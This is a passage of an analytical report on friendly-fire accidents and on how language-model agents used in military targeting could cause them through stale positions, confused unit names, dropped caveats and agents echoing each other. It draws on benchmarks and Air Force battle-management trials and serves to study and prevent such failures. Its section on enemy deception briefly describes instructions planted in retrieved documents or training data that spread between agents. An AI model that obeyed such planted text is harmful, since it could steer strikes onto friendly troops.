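Hawley doubts that giving operators more control is enough. He thinks a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, regardless of the rules on human control. People are bad at watching a screen for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. The general who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's review described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

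Hawley would keep automation, because people who had to approve each step could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. The response to the second shootdown shows the risk of requiring too much human approval. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

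By 2017 the Army had increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But training was still not much longer, and Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Why most alarms can be false even when errors are rare

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the 2003 campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to one enemy missile. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by this much, most of the enemy warnings from even a very accurate classifier can be false, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

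Suppose, purely for illustration, that 4,000 friendly aircraft fly for each hostile missile, and that the computer misreads 0.1% of the friendly aircraft as hostile. It never misses a real missile. It will then label four friendly aircraft and one missile as hostile:

- False "hostile" labels: 4,000 × 0.001 = 4
- True "hostile" labels: 1
- Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong: 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

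An engineer could truthfully say that this computer is right about 99.9% of friendly aircraft. A crew looking at a hostile symbol would still be looking at a friend four times out of five. The answer depends heavily on both the error rate and the traffic, as these further invented cases show:

| Friendly aircraft per hostile missile | Friendly aircraft misread | False labels per true label | Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong |
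|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 98% |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 0.01% | 0.4 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% |

The last row is closer to the war that Safeguard's designers planned for. A crew there would be right to trust the same computer that misleads them in the second row, because there are few friends in the area and many incoming missiles. The error rate is the same in both rows, so a test that measures only the error rate would not reveal the danger.

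Patriot's actual record in 2003 was better than the example. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, and two of the 11 US engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. But most sorties were not a single, simple test for a Patriot crew. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 or so batteries deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny chance of error each time could lead to a shootdown.

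A second check helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it wrongly confirmed only one in ten of the first check's mistakes, the four false labels would fall to an average of 0.4, and the share of labels that are wrong would fall from 80% to 29%. If both checks depend on the same IFF device, as they partly did with the Tornado, the second may catch hardly any of the first's mistakes.

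The physicist Theodore Postol made a related argument at the time in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. He said the Iraqi air force was grounded, so there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. His argument is sound but incomplete, because the crews believed they were firing at missiles, which Iraq did have. They needed to know how rarely a missile symbol represented an actual missile.

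### USS Gettysburg and the way Aegis crews use automation

Aegis is the US Navy's system for tracking threats and controlling a ship's weapons. Like Patriot, it can automate much of an engagement, but the ship's commander can decide in advance which kinds of track it may engage by itself and leave the rest to people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Patriot and Aegis to argue that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. These choices can introduce or reduce automation bias. The paper adds that accidents remain possible, especially when people are under stress.

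In 1988 the US Navy's Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Early on 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It destroyed the first, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking the carrier's strike group that night.

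Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe the Navy's investigation, which found problems that began well before the launch. Gettysburg was responsible for the strike group's air defence but had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis, and the carrier's air defence briefing did not reach every unit involved.

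The ship's IFF and Link 16, the data network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both failed repeatedly during the deployment. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. According to TWZ, the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down. The ship had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

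The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and the strike group sent jets from the earlier attack to defend itself against drones and missiles. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. Later, some radio messages from returning aircraft went unanswered. Observers on Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown".

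Someone on the radio then called, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer had noticed friendly tracks where the staff thought they saw a missile. Even so, the officer in charge of the watch went almost five minutes without ordering a cease-fire, Air Force Times reports.

Investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire, which they said "could have been prevented by action at multiple levels". The Navy later found the same kind of IFF software problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

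In the 2003 Patriot incidents, a computer misidentified a track or generated a false one, and crews accepted the result. On Gettysburg, a person made the decision that Patriot's automatic mode leaves to the computer, but he relied on information from the same failing IFF and data link that fed the display. Human approval protects a friendly aircraft only if the person has information that the machine lacks, or at least knows when the machine's data are missing. These few cases cannot show which service is safer.

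### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences but did not specify whether the missiles were fired from the ground or the air.

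People familiar with the case soon pointed to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that one pilot had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). The Kuwaitis were on edge because an Iranian drone had just killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port.

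It is unclear whether the F-15Es' IFF was on. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that even without a friendly reply, the next step should have been to look at the aircraft, and that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian one. The 1994 shootdown is a reason to be cautious about relying on a visual check, since two pilots looked at two Black Hawks and still fired on them.

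Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* reports that investigators were also checking whether the Kuwaitis knew the American flight routes and whether communications between the two forces worked. By September, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), the US Congressional Research Service was listing all three losses as friendly fire, but that classification doesn't explain what caused them. None of these accounts mentions AI playing a part.

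Another case is too recent to explain. On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command calls "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that the Pentagon now intends to use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". Anyone searching for future cases will therefore need both terms.

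### The causes that recur

The investigated accidents have four causes in common. The Kuwait incident may have had some of the same causes, but there is too little evidence to say which.

| Cause | Black Hawks, 1994 | Patriot, 2003 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identity | Pilot saw Iraqi helicopters | Computer classified a Tornado as a missile | Crew took a jet for a cruise missile |
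| Wrong position | Controllers assumed the helicopters had landed | Radar showed a missile where there was none | Crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed |
| Missed coordination | Separate radio frequencies and a schedule without times | Missing communications equipment and a return route that ignored the batteries | Little time with the strike group and a briefing that did not reach everyone |
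| Too little time or authority to question | Controllers did not see Army helicopters as their job | About a minute to decide, after training to trust the system | A rapid attack, then almost five minutes without an order to cease fire |

Misidentification attracts the most attention because it is the last error before the shot, but it often follows from one of the others. In both 1994 and 2024, someone assumed that friendly aircraft were on the ground, so the next contact in that part of the sky did not appear to be friendly. A better camera or classifier would help identify such a contact, and so would an accurate record of which aircraft had landed.

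An unconfirmed figure from Afghanistan attributes about half of the examined civilian deaths caused by US forces to misidentification. If the figure is right, it is the main evidence that better identification could save lives, but it depends on which incidents the analysis included and what counted as misidentification. The share could also be quite different for friendly troops, because civilians send no IFF reply and do not report their positions to a headquarters.

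In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis on the Tornado case, McCarthy (2013) argues that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, because the components interact in unsafe ways. The order to bring the launchers to ready fits this description. The launchers and the automatic mode worked as designed, and the officer's order was reasonable to anyone who did not know what the two would do together. McCarthy therefore calls for a second way to identify aircraft when the first fails, and a way to stop an engagement after launch.

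More time would have helped the Tornado, whose track was about to change, but it did not help the Black Hawks. The AWACS crew had eight minutes and a radio, and towards the end their screens showed the correct symbols, but none of them asked the fighter pilots to wait.

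## How could a language model or agent cause friendly fire?

Nobody has publicly identified a case of a language model or agent causing friendly fire. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that a source familiar with current US policy told CNN there is little clear guidance on how to stop AI-assisted targeting from leading troops to fire on their own side. In The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, warns that a single hallucination could trigger friendly fire. This is possible, but a false statement normally has to get past several checks before anyone fires, and the danger depends largely on which of those checks it gets past.

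At least seven kinds of error could lead to friendly fire. Some have occurred in military use or tests, while others have only been inferred from how the systems work.

| Error | Evidence | Protection it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or missing friendly positions | Civilian tests; inferred for troops | Position reports |
| Confused names or coordinates | Civilian tests on names; inferred for call signs and grid references | Position reports |
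| A plan without a coordination measure | Tests on legal limits in military scenarios; inferred for coordination measures | Coordination measures |
| An order that commander and model read differently | Military use between people; inferred for agents | The commander's approval |
| Agents with different pictures, or repeating one another | Inferred | The second check |
| Doubt that disappears in a summary | A related error in military use; inferred for friendly fire | Combat identification |
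| Enemy deception | Civilian use and tests; inferred for military systems | Any check that relies on the false data |

### A company that has moved

Suppose A Company reports its position at 08:30 from a road junction at grid reference 412735. The first three digits measure distance east and the last three measure distance north, in steps of 100 metres. The company then walks two kilometres north to a farm at 412755. A hill blocks its radio, so headquarters does not receive its new position.

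At 09:10 a drone films people and vehicles at the farm. An officer asks an agent for targets in front of A Company. The agent searches the database, which lists A Company at the junction and nobody at the farm, and proposes artillery fire on the farm.

The proposal follows from the data. A more capable model would help only if it considered that the position was 40 minutes old, or that the company had orders to advance.

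### Outdated or missing positions

Suppose A Company does get a second report through at 09:05. The database now holds two reports that mention A Company and a location. Many retrieval systems rank text by how closely it resembles the question. Both reports resemble it about equally, so these systems won't reliably rank the newer one first.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this problem with 468 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When both old and new versions were stored, a standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions. Sorting the top two matches by date raised the share of questions with the current fact ranked first from 46% to 92.5%. But the text given to the language model still included the outdated statement, and one of the two models tested answered worse with the sorted results than with the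 unsorted ones.

Murshed also compared two systems that always put the same statement first, but one passed on more of the older versions. When the text showed no dates, their accuracy differed by 29.5 percentage points with one language model and 65.6 with the other. An agent that receives A Company's old and new positions without timestamps could easily choose the wrong one.

Sometimes a new fact makes an old one obsolete without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 such scenarios. In one, a user who cycles to work later reports a broken leg, so the model should stop suggesting bicycle routes. The best model answered 55.2% of the test questions correctly. Models often found the newer fact but did not act on it, and they often accepted an outdated assumption in the user's question. In a military setting, A Company might request water at the farm. The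 request implies that the company has left the junction, but nobody has filed it as a position report.

An agent may also reuse a position that it looked up earlier. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people when an agent should look something up again rather than rely on what it already had, then compared agents' choices with these judgements. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%, where random guessing would score 50%.

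Models are getting better at keeping track of what has changed. *Supersede* (2026) reports that OpenAI's memory system correctly updated outdated information 75.1% of the time in 2026 on OpenAI's own test, up from 9.4% in 2024. In *Words to World* (2026), 15 tasks had timing requirements. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 met all of the requirements on 10 of these tasks, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol each did so on 8. Opus 5 did worse when the researchers ran it with different agent software, so results for a model alone may not predict how a complete system will perform.

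None of these tests used troop positions, though *ChronoState* (2026) notes that real-time sensing and autonomous systems also depend on a trusted measure of elapsed time. Troop positions may be harder to track than cyclists' careers because they change within minutes, but military reports usually include a time, which makes them easier to put in order.

When a report is missing, nothing in the database shows that it is missing. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts, then removed some of the information. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 out of 1 for decision quality with all the information, 0.74 with 40% removed and 0.52 with 60% removed. Models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for what was missing, and they often relied on whatever simple figures remained, such as troop numbers.

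These scores provide little information about friendly fire in particular. Preserving one's own force counts for only two of the ten points, so a plan that ignored it could still score 0.8. Three of the tested models also served as the judges.

### Confused names, call signs and coordinates

Many battalions have an A Company, so a headquarters that supports two battalions may have two A Companies on its map. Call signs can change during an operation, and neighbouring villages can have similar names. An agent has to work out which reports concern the same unit before it can tell which is the latest.

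Murshed tested something similar with ordinary names. When later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", similarity search put the current fact first for 11% of questions, down from 46%. A method that looked for exact full names fell from 97% to 17%. A method that tolerated spelling differences reached 71%, and 83% when it also worked out whom the question was about.

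Military software can also refer to the same unit by different names. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) describes a rule-based program, not a language model, that warned of friendly fire in a simulated battle. At 08:05 two copies of the program flagged the same danger, but one listed the second unit as "3 Plt, B" and the other as "3-3-B-2-66". An officer from the unit's brigade would probably recognize at once that these were the same unit, but other software would need a table of names to match them.

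Suppose A Company's message from the farm does arrive, signed "Alpha". If the database lists the company under its full designation, the agent may treat Alpha as a different unit and leave A Company's recorded position at the junction. It may also assign the message to the other battalion's A Company. In both cases, the system has received the report that should have protected the company but has recorded it against the wrong unit.

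Coordinates carry a similar risk. The junction at 412735 and the farm at 412755 are two kilometres apart, but their grid references differ by a single digit. If an agent rewrites coordinates as part of its text, it could get that digit wrong and move a target by two kilometres, and the wrong reference would look just as valid as the right one. We can only infer how often current models make such mistakes with call signs or grid references.

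### A plan without a coordination measure

An agent that writes a plan has to find the current coordination line, recognise that it applies to the target and include the resulting condition in the plan. If the agent misses any of these steps, the plan will still look complete.

The closest evidence comes from *WARBENCH*, which tested whether models complied with legal limits, such as the protection of hospitals. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned 90.4% of the applicable limits and complied in 92.0% of cases. The weakest model, small enough to run on a laptop, mentioned 25.4% and complied in 31.0%. Models that mentioned more limits also complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations come from failing to notice a limit rather than disregarding one the model has identified. When five of the models reasoned step by step before answering, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8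 percentage points.

Legal limits are an imperfect substitute for coordination measures. A model's training data includes a great deal about the protection of hospitals, but the model has no information about a coordination line drawn that morning unless someone supplies it. However, a line on a map is exact, so a conventional program can check whether a target is on the wrong side of it. It is much harder to check whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians.

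In the example, headquarters moved its coordination line from just north of the junction to beyond the farm when A Company set off. The agent finds the earlier version of the line, so the farm appears to lie beyond it, and the plan omits the call to headquarters required for a target short of the line. The officer reviewing the plan would have to notice the missing call, which is harder than spotting a wrong statement.

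### An order that commander and model read differently

The officer asked for targets "in front of A Company" and may have meant in front of the company's current position. The agent measured from the junction, so it counted the company's own position as "in front".

Freestone notes that words such as "here" and "that" refer to whatever the speakers have in view. Orders also leave out shared aims, such as avoiding casualties. An agent could cause friendly fire by measuring from the wrong place, even though current language models have learned from their training text that armies don't want to shell their own soldiers.

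Once the agent converts the request into a fixed-format message, the message doesn't show how vague the request was. A message to the artillery must contain a grid reference, and 412755 looks equally precise whether the officer named the farm or the agent guessed which farm the officer meant.

People have misread orders in this way, and Freestone gives the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War as an example. Freestone recommends a back brief, in which the receiver explains in its own words what it is about to do. If the agent answered, "I will look north of 412735, where A Company was at 08:30", the officer would have a good chance of catching the mistake. Having the agent read the order back would not help, because it would repeat "targets in front of A Company" and the officer would agree. Back briefs take time, and Freestone points out that they don't guarantee that the agent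 will do what it has described.

He also advises the Australian Army not to let agents issue orders or interact directly with command-and-control systems, except in simulations or tightly controlled tests. That would probably rule out much of what the Pentagon plans for its Agent Network. Freestone thinks agents would have to pose less risk than armies accept between people, partly because an army can't hold a machine responsible for a mistake. The opposing argument is that if agents misread fewer orders than tired staff officers do, keeping them out would lead to more deaths. To settle this, an army would have to give the same orders to both and count the misreadings. For now, the danger from agents in this role is inferred from human experience and from how agents work.

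### Agents that disagree, or repeat one another's errors

Several agents may share the work on one strike, with one watching the drone footage, another looking for targets and a third checking for friendly troops. If each keeps its own copy of the common operational picture, some copies may be older than others. Suppose A Company's 09:05 position report reaches headquarters, but the agent that checks for friendly troops still has the 08:30 picture. It will approve the strike even though the correct position is available elsewhere in the headquarters.

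The agents may also agree only because they are relying on the same observation. Suppose the first agent writes "movement at the farm" and the second turns this into "probable enemy platoon at the farm". The third searches for supporting evidence, finds both documents and reports that two sources place the enemy there, although both documents are based on footage from one camera. Human staffs make this mistake too, but agents could make it within seconds, before anyone has checked where the second report came from.

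Agreement between copies of a program can mislead people when the copies share the same data. In the rule-based program of 2011, copies at battalion and company level detected the same threats at the same time because they worked from the same sensor tracks. The designers chose this arrangement so that a senior officer's copy did not have to wait for a junior officer's report, and so that most of each copy's functions would continue if it lost contact with the others. But if a shared track was wrong, every copy would be wrong. Agents built on language models could mislead a military staff in the same way, though this is an inference. How often it would happen probably depends on how much data the agents share and whether they run on the same model.

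### Doubt that disappears in a summary

The database shows "no friendly units reported near the farm since 08:30". A summary may shorten this to "no friendly units near the farm", which is false. A drone operator's note might describe six to eight people, possibly armed, with trees hiding their uniforms. If the summary calls them an enemy squad, the officer no longer sees a reason to look again.

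This weakens combat identification, which depends on keeping "unknown" separate from "enemy". A summary can mislabel an unknown contact as hostile by changing one word.

In the nearest case in military use, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after a false AI-assisted intelligence report about its cargo (Ruberry, 2026, in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). Public accounts describe a misidentification, and it is unclear whether the original material contained doubts that the AI removed. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in and around nuclear command systems may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

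Human staff officers also drop caveats, especially when a commander wants a one-page summary. A language model could well do better if its instructions require it to keep the time and source of every statement. The risk is greatest when each summary in a series is based only on the one before, because a caveat left out of one will be missing from those that follow.

### Enemy deception

Armies have long used decoys and false radio messages to deceive each other. In the example, an enemy could benefit from making the farm look hostile or making A Company appear to be somewhere else. An agent that relies on the false data might then propose the strike even if it is working correctly.

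Attackers can also manipulate language models by planting instructions. According to Freestone, these can arrive with a user's request, in documents the model retrieves or in its training data, and they can spread from one agent to another. Security researchers have demonstrated such attacks on civilian systems. The AI Now Institute warns that adversaries could use such weaknesses to affect military decisions, but there is no public case of this on a battlefield. Freestone advises armies to assume that someone will eventually compromise these systems.

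False reports may do more damage than missing ones. In *WARBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, but only 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced the same share. Models tended to pick one version and ignore the contradiction. The conflicting reports came from apparently credible sources, which made the test hard, and human staffs might also have done badly on it.

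False data planted by an enemy can defeat any protection that relies on it. Defeating several protections at once is harder if they draw on separate sources. An enemy who makes the farm look hostile in one database still has to deceive the officer who ordered A Company to go there.

### What could still stop the strike

The simplest safeguard is the time beside A Company's symbol on the map. At a walking pace of four kilometres an hour, the company could have covered about 2.7 kilometres between 08:30 and 09:10, and the farm is only two kilometres away. An officer who saw the time could work out that the company might be at the farm, and try to contact it or a neighbouring unit before approving the strike. But the officer may never see the time if they read only the agent's answer.

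Coordination measures could save the company even if its radio isn't working, because they depend on the plan rather than a report from the field. Headquarters ordered the advance, so it can move the line before the company sets off. Any check against the new line would then show that nobody may fire at the farm without first calling headquarters. This safeguard fails if the agent still has the old line, or if the company advances earlier or further than planned.

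IFF offers less protection here. Soldiers on foot may carry nothing that can answer a query, so the officer can infer very little from a lack of reply. Their vehicles might reply if equipped to. Otherwise, someone has to identify them by looking at the drone footage again. A drone, unlike the fighter jets over Iraq in 1994, can stay overhead for a longer look.

All these protections can fail together if the agent uses one database to fill in the checks on the officer's screen. The officer may then see three green ticks that all depend on the 08:30 report.

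### How small errors add up

Suppose the agent has to complete five steps. It finds the latest position, matches it to the right unit, applies the current coordination lines, interprets the officer's request and writes up the result. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance that all five are right is:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.951

About 951 of 1,000 recommendations would be free of errors, and about 49 would contain at least one. The 99% is an assumption for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

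| Each step is right | Flawed recommendations per 1,000, five steps | Flawed recommendations per 1,000, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 226 | 401 |
| 99% of the time | 49 | 96 |
| 99.9% of the time | 5 | 10 |

Most of these errors, such as a misspelled village name or an overlooked enemy truck, would not endanger friendly troops. But someone has to find the dangerous ones, and at the planning speed that Palantir claims for Maven, there would be little time to do it.

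The calculation assumes that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. In practice, errors are probably correlated. For example, one old database entry could cause errors in several steps of the same recommendation. If each of the five steps is wrong 1% of the time, the number of flawed recommendations out of 1,000 can range from 10, if all five steps fail on the same ones, to 50, if no two errors fall on the same one. Correlation could therefore make the number much lower than calculated, but hardly any higher.

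Correlated errors are harmful because they weaken the checks, as the shared IFF fault did with the Tornado. A second agent that normally misses one error in ten would miss about five of the 49 flawed recommendations, but it could miss nearly all of them if it relies on the same outdated entry as the first.

Errors that share a cause also come in clusters. If one radio relay fails, every recommendation in that sector may rely on old positions until someone repairs the relay. An average of 49 errors per 1,000 recommendations could mean several weeks with few errors, then a morning when the agent repeatedly proposes strikes on the same friendly battalion.

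### The same model as a safeguard

The agent that proposes fire on the farm could also warn that A Company might be there. The rule-based program of 2011 already did a simple version of this. When someone called for fire close to friendly troops, it warned that person and asked for confirmation. If the person confirmed, it also alerted the troops near the target.

The program also watched for units that came too close to each other. Warning about every pair within weapons range would have produced far too many alerts, so it raised one only when a unit crossed a boundary in the plan into another unit's area and came within weapons range. It could not detect some other dangers, such as a unit facing the wrong way inside its own area.

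The program's developers tested it on a detailed military simulator. During the busiest 90 minutes, it received more than 45,000 events. The battalion's copy issued 78 alerts over the whole exercise, nine of them about friendly fire. Alerts appeared less than two seconds after the relevant information arrived. The developers and military experts judged that the program had caught every important situation and that fewer than 10% of its alerts were not worth issuing. These judgements were subjective, and the simulated units' positions were up to date, whereas A Company's position is not.

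The program also had alerts for units whose position was unknown or did not match the plan. In one case, it reported that a platoon was a kilometre off its route, and seven minutes later it warned that the platoon was in danger of friendly fire. If A Company's orders put it at the farm by 09:00 and its last report puts it at the junction, such a program could flag the mismatch before anyone asks for targets.

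A language model could read radio logs, supply requests and chat messages, which often show where a unit is even when nobody has entered its position in a database. The model could find A Company's request for water at the farm and suggest that the company may have moved. A conventional program could then measure the distance to the target and check the coordination lines, which it does more reliably than a language model.

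A model that is too unreliable to choose targets could still be useful for warnings. A false warning that friendly troops are near a target usually means someone has to make an extra call, while a wrongly proposed target may get people killed. But the delay from a false warning can be dangerous when soldiers under attack are waiting for artillery support. Officers might also start to treat the absence of a warning as permission to fire, in which case a missed warning could be worse than having no system.

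To work, the safeguard would need:

- a time-stamped position for every friendly unit, including allied ones, and a clear mark when a report is overdue
- routes, timings and boundaries from the current plan in a form that software can read
- the latest coordination measures, with the period for which each is valid
- a list of the names and call signs that each unit uses
- access to radio logs and other messages, with their original wording and source

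Testers should place friendly troops in the target area in many realistic scenarios, with some of their reports late, missing, false or under an unfamiliar name. They should count missed warnings separately from false ones, because overall accuracy could be high even if the system missed a dangerous number of warnings. If the system gave a warning in all of 300 independent cases that called for one, testers could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 cases of that kind. They should also run the rule-based program on the same cases to see whether the language model adds anything. Officers should take part under time pressure to test whether they hold fire when warned, since even a correct warning about the farm would not protect A Company otherwise.

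## How good are AI-made battle plans?

In the US Air Force's experiments, the best software produced workable plans about twice as often as people did, and in far less time. It is not public whether that software was a language model. Language models are still weak at the analysis that comes before a plan. In October 2026, the best of 20 models got 62% of an expert checklist right. None of the published results shows how often an AI-made plan would endanger friendly troops.

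### DASH-2: fast plans with subtle errors

The Air Force calls its experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. It has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and each 2025 sprint covered one of them. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers had two weeks in Las Vegas to build tools for that decision, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

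DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. The developers watched crews do this without help, then tested their tools in 45-minute simulations, often sitting next to the users. At the end, the Air Force compared crews working with and without the software.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software therefore produced 400 times as many plans per minute. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the speed-up at only 16 times, but he may have been counting the whole decision, including the time people spend on it.

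Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude described one kind of mistake to The War Zone in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software proposed an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather, which can hide a target's heat from the weapon's sensor. Such a plan names a real weapon and a real target, so a reviewer will notice the problem only if they know how the sensor works and check the forecast.

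The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. If only 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be faulty. The tools ranked their suggestions, so the faulty ones may have been near the bottom, but the Air Force has not published how often the top suggestion was wrong.

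### What the 97% in DASH-3 means

At DASH-3 in September 2025, the tools had to produce more complete plans. A bomber, for example, might approach its target by several routes, each requiring different refuelling, surveillance and protection from air defences. American, Canadian and British personnel took part.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's official account. The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than a minute. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations.

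He later told reporters why the comparison favoured the software, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately given people trained mostly in air operations unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. The people forgot much of it under pressure, while the software, which was also new to the scenario, could look up every page.

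The company behind the best tool had also put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A real headquarters could prepare data such as a missile's range in advance. It would be much harder to do this for the radio reports that arrive during a battle and show where friendly units have gone.

The 97% is also the score of the best tool, and picking the best tool after the test tends to exaggerate how good it is. Suppose seven tools all make valid plans 90% of the time and judges assess 30 plans from each. The chance that at least one tool gets 29 or 30 right by luck alone, scoring 97% or more, is about 76%. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans it judged. Still, this kind of luck could hardly explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%.

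The developers had also practised during the sprints, trying their software in war games similar to the Air Force's own scenario, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but it makes the final score weaker evidence of how the software would perform in a different kind of battle.

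DASH-3 also does not show whether the developers had fixed the weather problem. According to Henley, the simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

### Were the tools language models?

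The Air Force has not said which company made the best tool or which techniques it used. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that companies could design their tools however they liked (*Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*). In Osborn (2026), *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*, Ohlund mentions agents and language models when discussing the year's experiments, while a colleague emphasises "solid coding and programming problem solving".

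One participant, the software company Raft, advertises its product as "agentic AI". The company claims a 99% success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations in under two seconds, according to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*. No public source links Raft to the 97% result.

Some of the tools probably combined a language model with conventional software. A program that works through combinations of aircraft and weapons can easily produce 6,000 solutions an hour, or 100 a minute, but this would be an odd way to use a language model. If the best tool chose its plans with conventional code, its score shows that computers can plan well from clean data but is little evidence about language models. The absence of hallucinations would also be unsurprising, though the tool could still make errors. As a McKinsey consultant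 pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, every kind of AI model has problems with accuracy.

### Did "viable" include safety from friendly fire?

Nobody has published the definition of "viable and tactically valid". According to Ohlund, the software factored in risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. Risk might include danger to friendly units, or only danger from the enemy.

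The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) invited companies to a sprint on generating courses of action. The laboratory planned to assess the speed, correctness and completeness of decisions, along with the user's experience. It also wanted each plan to cover where all the participants would end up afterwards, which would help keep them out of each other's way. But the published description does not mention friendly fire or coordination measures.

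A plan could therefore pass as viable because the aircraft has enough fuel and the weapon suits the target, even if a friendly patrol is next to that target.

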